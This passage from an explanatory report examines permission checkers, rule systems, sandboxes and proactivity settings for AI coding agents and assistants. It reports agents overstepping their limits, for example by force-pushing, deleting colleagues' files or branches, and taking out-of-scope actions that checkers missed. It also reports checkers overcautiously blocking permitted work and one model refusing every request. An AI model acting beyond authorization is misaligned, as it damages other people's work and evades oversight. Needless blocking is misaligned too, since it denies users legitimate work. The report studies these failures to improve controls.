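Anthropic also looked at everyday use, examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how much harm each session involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have been doing different work in each. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other,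 which would lower that mode's percentage without making it safer.

Anthropic described the 17 percent miss rate as a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but as arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A loose remark read as consent

Anthropic found that when the checker wrongly approved an action, it had usually identified the danger but mistakenly treated something the user had said as permission.

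In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a programmer proposes for a shared project, and cleaning one up could mean rewriting its description or removing leftover code. The agent proposed a force-push, which replaces the history stored on the server and can erase other people's work. The checker correctly identified the force-push but treated the user's remark as consent to it. It also made this kind of error by treating a user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent to a new one. A calendar assistant's checker could likewise accept "sort out Thursday" as permission for the assistant to move the budget review.

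Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. The problem is hard because people give permission in loose language. A checker that required users to name every command would block much of the work they wanted, while one that accepted any related remark could treat a broad request as permission for almost anything.

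For dangerous actions that a user can authorize, Anthropic now requires a message that directly describes the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, and neither does "you can force-push", because the user has to name the branch, the line of work that the push would overwrite. The permission normally covers one action, so a second force-push needs new consent. A language model still has to apply these rules, and it can misread a message as it did before.

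### Requests that leave the limits open

Independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a request has a clear goal but unclear limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* describes their benchmark, AmPermBench, which contains 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or branches. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they could match, and whether those targets belonged to a low-impact or high-impact environment. One asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". For each request, the researchers listed the targets the agent was allowed to change and placed similar but forbidden targets beside them.

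In an April 2026 test, Claude Code in auto mode attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were out of scope, and 115 of those 142 went through, a miss rate of 81.0 percent (95 percent interval, 73.8 to 87.4 percent). Another language model labeled which actions were out of scope, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

Part of the problem was that the checker does not review edits inside the project folder. Ninety-three of the actions were such edits, and 51 of those were out of scope. These edits are exempt on the assumption that they are ordinary coding, but some of the files in this test recorded which jobs and stored objects existed.

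The checker also performed no better than chance on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7 percent of the out-of-scope actions and 31.9 percent of the permitted ones. The agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with the checker, compared with 29.7 percent when nothing reviewed its actions.

The checker seems to have judged actions mostly by how harmful they looked, and much less by whether the user had authorized them. In the high-impact environments, its miss rate was lower than in the others (74.7 percent against 88.1), but its false-block rate was much higher (34.8 percent against 9.2). A command to delete one specific branch, for example, looks routine even when the branch belongs to a colleague.

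In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They labelled each action by comparing its target with the list of permitted targets, without using a model. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54 percent), Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80 percent), and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93 percent). The checkers also blocked 37, 31 and 10 percent of permitted actions, respectively. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker reviewed a different agent's actions.

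Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions, changing one condition at a time. With a stronger model as the checker, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused every second-stage request and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134 of 224 permitted actions from other tasks.

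More information about the targets didn't reduce misses either. Across nine models tested with the same procedure, the overall miss rate was 58 percent with the usual input, 62 percent with tool results added, and 59 percent with both tool results and each target's current details, such as its owner.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposes deleting some of someone else's files. The benchmark's rules allow it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Information about who owns each file doesn't help a checker that hasn't been told ownership matters.

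Not all of these are clearly failures of judgment. Authorization can be implied, and a new employee given the same request might guess that a colleague's files were off limits. But the employee might also ask, while these checkers can only allow or block. When the text supports either answer, a wrong decision may be due more to missing information than to a weak model.

### Why the checker's results vary so much

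In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, Claude Code's checker failed to block 11 percent of the planted commands. The same product's checker had a miss rate of 54 percent in AmPermBench, but the two tests used very different actions. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous from their text alone. In AmPermBench, a permitted cancellation and a forbidden one can look identical apart from the job number.

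| Test | Actions the checker should block | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 actions after requests with unclear limits | 54% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions after requests with unclear limits, including unchecked edits | 81% |

A checker's miss rate therefore depends on the set of actions it checks. Suppose 90 percent of an agent's out-of-scope actions are blatant and the checker misses 11 percent of them, while the other 10 percent are subtle and it misses 80 percent of those. The overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 80 = 17.9 percent. These proportions are invented, but they show that a checker could miss most subtle cases and still have a moderate overall miss rate.

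False-block rates also depend on which actions are tested. Anthropic's 0.4 percent came from ordinary programming, which is mostly harmless. The 37 percent in Yang and colleagues' test, AmPermBench, came from cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting things, which can look dangerous even with permission. Someone working alone on a project can probably expect results closer to Anthropic's, while a team that shares a cluster has more reason to worry about the AmPermBench results.

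### One sentence about scope

To test whether missing rules caused the errors, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request. The sentence named the environment the agent could change, the owner of the permitted targets and, for most tasks, the project or software component they belonged to. For example, it might permit the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login component, without listing the individual files. The checkers reviewed the same recorded actions with and without the sentence.

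| Checker | Miss rate without | Miss rate with | False-block rate without | False-block rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, whereas making a checker stricter usually lowers one and raises the other. The drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. The rates without the sentence differ from the earlier ones because the researchers ran the checkers again and the answers changed. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

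Once the rules were explicit, tool results became useful because they gave information about the targets. In the common procedure, the scope sentence cut misses from 58 to 9 percent, and adding tool results cut them to 2 percent. Tool results helped most with job cancellations, where the command may contain only a job number. Given the scope sentence but no tool results, the models missed 60 percent of out-of-scope cancellations because they couldn't tell whose job it was; adding tool results reduced this to 4 percent. Claude Code and Qwen Code withhold these results from their checkers, so even a perfectly worded limit can fail if the checker can't connect a job number to its owner.

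Codex's remaining errors had another cause. Its checker rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope sentence, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. A user who has ruled something out presumably wants it blocked even if the damage would be small.

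The scope sentence had an even larger effect on the agents. Without it, 91 of the 384 task runs across the three products ended with changes outside the permitted scope. When the agents repeated all 384 runs with the sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code, from 34 to 99 percent for Codex and from 21 to 49 percent for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons. The agents seem to have overstepped mostly because they had not been told the limits.

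Users don't have to repeat such a sentence in every request. Claude Code's checker also receives the project's file of standing instructions, and a separate setting lets users describe in ordinary language which systems they trust and which are sensitive. But somebody still has to know what to include. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so each one contained every rule that mattered. A real user might write "only my jobs" and forget to exclude the live environment. The researchers didn't test incomplete sentences or measure how often an agent would have to ask questions to learn the missing rules.

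## Rules that allow, ask about or forbid kinds of action

A scope sentence made the checkers in Yang and colleagues' test far more accurate, but a language model still had to interpret and apply it. Category rules don't need a model for this. The user writes a pattern and a decision, such as "ask about commands that begin with `git push`". When the agent proposes an action, ordinary software compares it with the pattern, then allows it, asks the user or refuses.

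### What a rule can match

The broadest rules apply to a whole tool, such as the shell, which runs typed commands. Narrower rules apply to a command, a folder or a website. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, `npm test *` covers the test command with any options, and `./secrets/**` covers everything in the `secrets` folder.

If a rule forbids a whole tool, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's input, so the agent has no reason to propose using it. Google's *Policy engine*, which documents the rules in its coding agent Gemini CLI, describes the same approach. If a rule forbids only certain commands, the agent still has the tool, and the software refuses matching commands when the agent tries to run them.

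Rules that limit recipients or amounts are harder to write. Some Claude Code rules can match a value the agent passes to a tool, such as an email address. But these rules compare text, so they can't express "payments over 100 dollars". For that, the user needs a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before an action and that can block it.

### Which rule takes precedence, and who sets it

Rules often overlap. If one rule allows all `git` commands and another asks about `git push`, a push matches both. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later match is narrower. A user who forbids all commands for Amazon's cloud therefore can't make an exception for the harmless one that lists files.

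OpenAI's *Rules* describes a similar order for Codex, where the most restrictive matching rule applies. The *permissions.json reference* for Cursor, another coding product, describes its editor's lists of commands and connected tools that may run without approval. The arrangement differs in Cursor's command-line tool, which also has a deny list that takes precedence.

| Product | What a rule can match | Which rule applies | Who can set rules |
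|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Tool, command, folder, web domain, some input values | Deny, then ask, then allow | User, project, organization |
| Codex | Start of a command that would run outside the sandbox | The most restrictive | User, trusted project, administrator |
| Gemini CLI | Tool, start of a command, text in the tool's input | The one with the highest priority number | User, extension, administrator |
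| Cursor | Start of a command, connected tool | Editor: allowlist only; command line: deny before allow | User, project, team administrator |

In Gemini CLI, each rule has a number from 0 to 999 and belongs to a tier. The user's rules are in tier 4 and the administrator's are in tier 5. The software calculates

final priority = tier + number / 1000

If a user forbids `git push` and gives the rule the highest possible number, its priority is 4 + 999/1000 = 4.999. An administrator's rule that allows `git push` has a priority of at least 5, so the push goes ahead. In Claude Code, the user's ban would hold, because a deny rule from any level overrides an allow rule from any other. However, on a personal account with no organization settings, an add-on the user has installed can override even a deny rule. Google's numbers allow exceptions, but one badly chosen number can cancel a ban.

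Google still offers Gemini CLI to businesses and developers with paid keys, but Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that individual developers and free users would have to move to a newer product, Antigravity. According to the developer wiki Enola.dev, Antigravity applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

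Rules can also come from a downloaded project, which the user may not trust. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, since they only restrict the agent, but ignores its allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder. Codex loads a project's rules only if the user trusts the project.

### Banning a command and banning its effect

Suppose a programmer has written four rules:

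| Pattern | Decision |
|---|---|
| `git *` | Allow |
| `git push *` | Ask |
| `git push origin --delete *` | Deny |
| `curl *` | Deny |

After finishing a feature, the agent proposes `git push origin --delete old-login`, which would delete the `old-login` branch from the team's server. The command matches the first three rules. Claude Code blocks it, and so would Codex with equivalent rules. Gemini CLI would run it if the user had given the first rule the highest number. Cursor's editor has no deny list, so putting `git` on its allowlist also allows the deletion.

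The third rule bans a particular command wording, so it treats a user's own leftover branch the same as one a colleague is still using. It also doesn't cover every way of deleting a branch, and Anthropic warns that a command rule is not a security boundary around the program it names. To block deletion by any method, the team has to put the limit where every deletion request must arrive, for example by protecting the branch on the server or giving the agent an account without permission to delete branches.

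Suppose the agent proposes sending a test report to a contractor's website with `curl`, a program that transfers data over the web. The fourth rule blocks the upload, but it would also block a harmless `curl` request to a program on the user's own computer. The user's real concern is where the file goes. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes rules for the company's own staff that are based on destination. Codex may contact expected sites, must not contact certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

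Even a rule based on destination can be too coarse, because the same code-hosting site might hold both a company's private projects and pages that anyone can read. Claude Code's permission checker therefore looks up whether a push would go somewhere public, private or trusted. This gets closer to the effect the user cares about, but a language model again makes the decision.

### Hard denies

A hard deny is a ban that no request in the session can lift. According to Anthropic, the checker in auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. If it classifies sending the contractor's test report as such a transfer, the user can't override the block by writing "yes, send it" and has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Users and organizations can add their own hard denies.

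Hard denies forbid certain actions even if the user consents, so it doesn't matter if a checker misreads a loose remark as consent. But the checker must still recognize the action, and it could mistake a forbidden upload for a routine one. Software reliably applies a deny rule in the settings file, but only to actions that fit the rule's pattern.

Restrictions written in plain English may not stop the actions they describe. Cursor lets users give its checker instructions such as "Every AWS CLI command should go through approval first", but it calls these "steering, not enforcement", and an action that matches one can still go ahead.

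*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer profiles published by Anthropic, includes users' descriptions of the bans they chose. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Because the second ban is on an effect, it applies to any tool that can send a message.

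### Sandboxes

A sandbox removes an ability altogether. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to a command and to every program that command starts, however the command is worded. If the sandbox has no network access, no command inside it can upload the test report.

OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a default sandbox that blocks network access and typically limits file access to the current project. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a sandbox that lets commands change files in the project and, by default, read most files elsewhere on the computer. In October 2026, Cursor added a setting that requires approval for reading outside the project. Cursor's default network setting allows access to sites on a built-in list that programmers commonly need.

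Sandboxes can also replace prompts. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command normally runs without a prompt even if the user has a rule to ask about every shell command. A specific rule, such as one for `git push`, still produces a prompt. The general rule presumably exists because a shell command could do almost anything, but a sandbox limits what it can do.

But a sandbox restricts an agent less if the agent can run commands outside it. If a command fails in Cursor's sandbox, the agent can retry it outside, subject to the permission checker, much as in Codex. An organization can set a firmer limit by restricting which modes its staff can use. OpenAI's administrators, for example, allow only sandboxed modes. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, once an administrator has listed the permitted profiles (named sets of access rights), Codex blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds later.

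A sandbox around the shell doesn't cover everything an agent can do. For example, Claude Code's sandbox doesn't apply to a connected email service, so a user who wants to stop the agent from sending outside messages needs a separate rule.

### Enforcement between the agent and its tools

A separate program can enforce the rules for connected services. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe one that sits between an agent and services such as Jira, which tracks tasks and faults. They call this Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement because the agent can't read, change or choose the rules. The agent never holds the password for the service, so its requests have to go through the program.

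Suppose an agent needs to summarize the open tasks of one project, but its account can read every project in the company. A program between the agent and the project data converts each request into an operation, a target and a set of fields. It checks the request against the rules, narrows it if necessary and passes it on. When the answer comes back, the program removes any records or fields the agent shouldn't receive.

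The rules come from two parties. The owner of the data sets the maximum permission, and whoever builds the agent can only reduce it. Each request starts out denied, and only the owner's rules can make it eligible. If deny ranks below hold and hold ranks below permit, an eligible request gets

decision = min(owner's decision, agent builder's decision)

The program applies the strictest rule set by the owner or the builder. If the owner permits an update but the builder wants it held for approval, the program holds it. If the owner denies the update, no rule the builder writes can allow it. Because the strictest rule always applies, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and adding a restriction can never give the agent more access.

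Millstone and colleagues tested the program with four models on 71 tasks, using imitation versions of Jira and another business service. They ran 3,621 trials across all conditions. They mainly compared agents given six written data-handling rules in their instructions with agents given the same rules plus the enforcement program.

| Outcome | No rules | Written rules | Written rules and enforcement |
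|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent completed the requested task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The written rules made the agents' answers more discreet but did much less to limit what they read or changed. Enforcement reduced the share of trials with any of the three failures from 57.6 to 0.2 percent. With each scenario weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95 percent interval: 27.7 to 54.9). In the remaining failures, an agent worked out a protected email address from information it was allowed to have.

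The drop in completed tasks is partly due to the choice of tasks. In 12 of the 71, the rules required the program to deny or hold the request, and the language model that graded the results counted those tasks as incomplete. Agents succeeded 90 percent of the time on the five tasks that should have passed through unchanged, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often the program would interfere with ordinary work. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version of the system.

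*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) enforces permission for one exact action instead of a category of actions. After the user approves an action, a trusted service issues a signed permission that specifies the action, its target and its details. A separate gateway holds the password for the target system. It checks that the request matches the permission, marks the permission as used and carries out the action. Permission to delete the branch `old-login` would not cover another branch or a second deletion. The permission can also specify which version of the target the user approved, so that the deletion would fail if a colleague added work to the branch after the approval.

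He and Yu tested whether simultaneous requests could use the same permission twice. They made 6,560 attempts to claim 82 permissions, and exactly one attempt per permission succeeded. In another test, 32 simultaneous requests produced a single change. The gateway also rejected requests whose target or details had changed since approval. These tests used scripted requests and an imitation target on one computer, so they show that the mechanism works but not how it would affect an agent's everyday performance.

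In one test, He and Yu deliberately wrote an overly permissive policy, and the gateway carried out a harmful action that the policy authorized. Enforcement can guarantee that the agent does only what the rules permit, but somebody still has to write rules that permit the right things. Neither system protects anything the agent can reach without going through it.

### How the number of settings grows

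Suppose a user wants a separate decision for each combination of six actions (read, draft, send, move, invite, delete), four groups of people (the user alone, the team, the rest of the company, outsiders) and three periods (working hours, evenings, holidays). That makes 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 decisions. One more action adds 12, and one more group adds 18.

Patterns reduce the work, because one rule such as "never send to outsiders" covers three of the 72. But patterns overlap, and the user has to know what happens when they do. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, any of which might conflict. Deny-first systems make this easier, because the user can tell whether an action is forbidden by checking only the deny rules. With priority numbers, the user has to compare every matching rule.

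Rules can also fail without anyone noticing. Google warns that if the name of a connected service contains an underscore, Gemini CLI may misread it and silently fail to apply a rule. Codex partly addresses this problem by letting users list examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, which it checks when it loads the rule. Users may also have to look for a rule in several places. Anthropic says that Claude Code reads settings from four files, plus any that an organization supplies.

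### The rules people write

In June 2026, before auto mode became the default, 49.5 percent of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one rule that allowed shell commands, according to Anthropic. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, such as allowing any command that begins with `python`, which lets any Python script run.

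It isn't clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of those who had written rules, about 24 percent of active users had such a broad rule. Either way, many people granted almost unlimited permission, even though the system let them make fine distinctions.

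Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with checks off. The 62 percent figure combines two very different choices, since "don't ask again" may cover only a harmless test command.

Anthropic used these figures to argue for its permission checker, but they don't show that users dislike narrow rules. The figures could reflect approval fatigue, or narrow rules that didn't stop enough prompts. The Garner Health manager in Vorwerck's profiles said that managing permissions before auto mode was a tedious cycle of maintaining lists of approved commands, only to have combined commands rejected. Someone in that position might allow all Python commands to get the work done. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside such broad allow rules so that the checker can review the commands.

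### Lessons from phone permissions

Phone makers faced a similar choice about when to ask for permission. Until 2015, Android showed people a list of everything an app could access and asked them to accept it all at installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list. Only 3 percent of respondents to its online survey correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

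Android then began to ask when an app first needed something, such as the user's location. The request is easier to understand at that point, but the answer carries over to later situations that may be different. Someone might let a map app use their location while they are looking for a restaurant but object if it does the same overnight. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded how apps on 36 people's phones used protected data, then interviewed the owners. At least 80 percent of the owners would have blocked at least one request, and overall the owners wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

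In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues studied 131 phone users and built software that took context into account. It predicted each user's permission decisions from their earlier choices and behavior, and asked only when a prediction was uncertain. The predictions were correct 96.8 percent of the time, with about a quarter as many errors as asking only at first use.

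"Don't ask again" in a coding agent has the same weakness as asking at first use. For example, if a user approves `git push` while working alone on an experiment, the saved rule still applies after three colleagues join the project. Context-based permission resembles a permission checker, but the phone result may not carry over to agents. Phones have fairly few protected resources, and the software could learn from many similar decisions, but an agent can propose actions that its user has never considered. Matching a person's usual choices is also a weak test for rare actions that could do serious damage.

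### Fine rules or a few good defaults

With fine-grained rules, users don't have to choose between forbidding too much and allowing too much. Such rules also suit organizations, because one specialist can write them for hundreds of people. The 72 decisions are then less of a burden, since the company makes them only once.

A few defaults are probably a better starting point for individuals. Most people won't make 72 decisions before they have used an agent, and people in Yan's study who set rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who judged each action as it came up. The defaults should cover effects that nearly everyone would want to control. Cursor's editor has separate protections against deleting files, changing files outside the project and using the browser without approval. The people in Vorwerck's profiles also singled out messages to colleagues and changes to live systems,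 though Anthropic chose whom to profile.

Users can then add exceptions as needed. If someone has approved the same test command ten times, a rule that allows exactly that command saves effort and adds little risk. A request to allow all of Python deserves more thought, and the software could offer a sandbox instead.

Defaults can also be too strict. If an agent asks about every file it edits, some users will turn the checks off, as they had for a quarter of interactive sessions in June. A default that lets the agent edit freely inside a sandbox, and requires it to ask only before something leaves the sandbox, may protect those users better because they are more likely to keep it on.

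## Settings for how often and when an agent takes initiative

Category rules determine which actions an agent may take, but not how often or when it may offer help. LookOut, a program described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), shows why those settings are hard to get right. It worked alongside Microsoft's mail and calendar software. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something or check the calendar. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut stayed silent, asked the user about scheduling, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to edit and save.

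### Thresholds for silence, asking and acting

Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome, which depends on what the program does and whether the user wanted help. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, the expected value of acting is

*p* × (value of acting if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if unwanted)

The expected values of asking and of silence have the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest.

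Suppose a calendar assistant could move Thursday's budget review. Moving it is worth 1 if the user wants that and −3 if not, because three colleagues would have to change their plans twice. Asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants the move and −0.2 if not, since the interruption costs 0.2 either way. Silence is worth 0. Then

acting = *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

asking = 0.8*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.2

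Asking is better than staying silent when *p* is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 4*p* − 3 is greater than *p* − 0.2, which happens when *p* is above 2.8/3, or about 0.93. The assistant therefore asks when *p* is between 0.2 and about 0.93.

Suppose a user on a deadline tells the assistant that interruptions are now twice as disruptive. Asking is then worth 0.6 if the user wants the move and −0.4 if not, or *p* − 0.4 on average. This raises the threshold for asking to 0.4 and lowers the threshold for acting to 2.6/3, or about 0.87.

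| Probability that the user wants the move | Interruption costs 0.2 | Interruption costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Silent | Silent |
| 0.30 | Asks | Silent |
| 0.60 | Asks | Asks |
| 0.90 | Asks | Acts |
| 0.95 | Acts | Acts |

The assistant drops its less promising questions, as the user hoped. But when it is 90 percent sure, it now moves the meeting without asking, and one in ten of those moves will be unwanted. More generally, if *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, *c* is the harm of an interruption, and *h* is the harm of an unwanted action, the assistant asks when *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*/*h* and acts without asking when *p* is higher. Raising *c* narrows the range for asking from both ends.

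This side effect depends on the action not interrupting the user. LookOut's actions opened a window on the screen, so Horvitz reasoned that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating, which raises the threshold for acting. An agent that moves a meeting in the background disturbs nobody at the time, and the user discovers the harm later.

"Interrupt me less" and "do less without me" are therefore different instructions and need separate settings. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes and let the program calculate the thresholds, or set the two thresholds directly. With the direct method, a user could raise the threshold for asking to 0.4 and leave the one for acting at 0.93. The permission ledger that Tang and colleagues propose is stricter because it excludes any action the user hasn't authorized from the agent's options. Under that limit, a higher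 penalty for interruptions can make the agent interrupt less but can't make it act without authorization.

This works only if the assistant estimates *p* well. If it is 95 percent sure that the user wants the meeting moved but is right only 80 percent of the time, it moves the meeting and gains 0.2 on average, when asking would have gained 0.6. The user can correct for this overconfidence by raising the threshold for acting, but probably won't know to do so until the assistant has moved a few meetings by mistake.

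### Caps, quiet hours and batches

Few people would want to enter utilities for their meetings, so most products offer simpler settings. The simplest is a cap on how many times the agent may contact the user in a day. Software can enforce a cap by counting messages, but a cap can also make the agent act more. Once the calendar assistant has sent its only message of the day, it can only choose between acting and doing nothing. It acts whenever 4*p* − 3 is above 0, that is, when *p* is above 0.75. At *p* = 0.8, the assistant would ask before moving a meeting if it had a message left, but would move the same meeting without asking if it had none. A user who caps messages needs to decide what the agent should do when they run out, and the safest choice is usually for it to hold its remaining questions until the next day.

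Quiet hours prevent an agent from contacting the user at certain times, such as overnight. They can create the same problem unless the agent treats waiting as an option. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent that stays silent now can observe more and decide later, so silence can be worth more than simply doing nothing. But quiet hours, like a fixed daily message, can delay a warning until it is too late, so they tend to need an exception for urgent matters. Either the user or the agent has to decide what is urgent.

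Batching collects several questions into one message. If six questions share a single interruption with a penalty of 0.2, each accounts for about 0.03. In the calendar example, the assistant would then ask when *p* is between about 0.03 and 0.99, and act without asking when *p* is higher. Batching therefore makes an agent more likely to ask, while a cap can make it more likely to act without asking. This calculation overstates the benefit of batching, because every item takes time to read and some will be out of date by the time the user sees them. A list of thirty questions would also encourage users to skim, as programmers admit they do with approval prompts.

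A trigger ties the agent's initiative to an event instead of a clock. LookOut's trigger was the user opening an email, but it waited before offering help. It waited longer on long messages because users took longer to read them before they wanted the calendar. It could also learn a user's reading pace, or the user could set the delay in seconds. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it, but left it up longer when help seemed more likely to be welcome.

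LookOut also had a manual mode, in which the program could put a red check mark on its icon instead of offering help on its own. The user could then hover over the icon to read the suggestion. This leaves the timing entirely to the user, who may never check the icon.

### What current assistants offer

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, checks at regular intervals whether anything needs doing. A separate setting controls where it sends messages from these checks, and the default is "none". According to a later copy of OpenClaw's documentation, the default interval is 30 minutes, or 48 checks a day. Users can restrict the checks to certain hours. For example, limiting them to between 08:00 and midnight would leave 32 a day. Users can also have the agent postpone a check while its helper agents are busy.

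With the default message setting, the agent can run all day without contacting anyone, and only its other permissions limit what it does during a check.

Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes similar check-ins for the company's Hermes agent. If the agent has nothing to report, it can end a check-in without sending a message. The software counts a check-in as soon as the agent starts running, even if the run then fails, and Nous Research warns that the count doesn't prove that a message was sent. Limiting runs is therefore different from limiting messages, and a user who wants fewer notifications would do better with a limit on messages.

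ChatGPT has had both a built-in limit on updates and schedules that users set. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* described a feature that did research each night, based on the user's past chats and feedback, and delivered the results the next day. Android Authority reported that the limit of one update a day was intentional. According to OpenAI's help page, Pulse could also draw on Gmail and Google Calendar, but only if the user switched on "Allow proactive activity" for each app.

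A notice on OpenAI's community forum, *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, later announced that Pulse's main feature would end within 14 days and suggested replacing it with a scheduled task. It included a prompt for a "Daily Pulse" of four to six items at 8:00 every morning. The scheduler controls the time, but the number of items now depends on the model following the prompt.

Scheduled tasks can also check for an event. In an example from OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user asks to be told when a package arrives, and ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of the user's Gmail. The user chooses separately whether notifications come by push message, email or both. The user should need only one notification about the package, even though the check may run 24 times a day.

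A user can also tell an assistant in conversation to write less often, although that lasts only as long as the agent remembers it.

### How often to help a programmer

The best evidence on frequency comes from programming assistants that offer help unprompted. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions. One version of the second assistant waited for a pause in the student's work and showed three suggestions at a time, at most every 20 seconds. A more persistent version showed five at a time, as often as every five seconds.

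Compared with the ordinary assistant, the slower version raised the share of tests that students' code passed by 18 percent and the persistent version raised it by 11.6 percent. These estimates are uncertain enough that the two versions may not differ. But 90 percent of the students who used the slower version preferred it to the ordinary assistant, compared with 47 percent of those who used the persistent one. Students called the persistent version "distracting" and "annoying". They opened more of its suggestions per task (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though these differences could be due to chance.

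Productivity figures alone would not have revealed how much students disliked the persistent version. People who dislike an assistant this much may turn it off, as some drivers do with warnings. It is unclear from the study how much of the dislike came from frequency, because the persistent version also showed more suggestions and lacked some of the instructions that guided the content of suggestions in the other version. Some students asked to be able to change the frequency themselves or to turn suggestions on only when they wanted them.

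### Choosing the moment

Well-timed interruptions can be useful, but software can easily misread what a person is doing. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) built a programming assistant called Codellaborator that could send messages and edit code in response to six kinds of event. They tested it with 18 computer science students, alongside a version that did not show the agent's activity and one that only answered requests.

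The two proactive versions took the initiative 398 times. Students engaged with 53.3 percent of these interventions, ignored or didn't notice 34.7 percent, and found 12.1 percent disruptive. They engaged most often after pasting several lines of code (73.1 percent), writing a comment (69.2 percent) or running a program (66.7 percent). When they had just finished a block of code, they ignored about half the interventions, many of which only acknowledged the code and asked whether students needed more help.

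Inactivity was a poor trigger. Pu and colleagues had expected a student who did nothing for 30 seconds to have attention to spare or be stuck, but students said they were often thinking hard and preferred to try the problem themselves before getting help. Highlighting code was also ambiguous, since some students did it just to focus.

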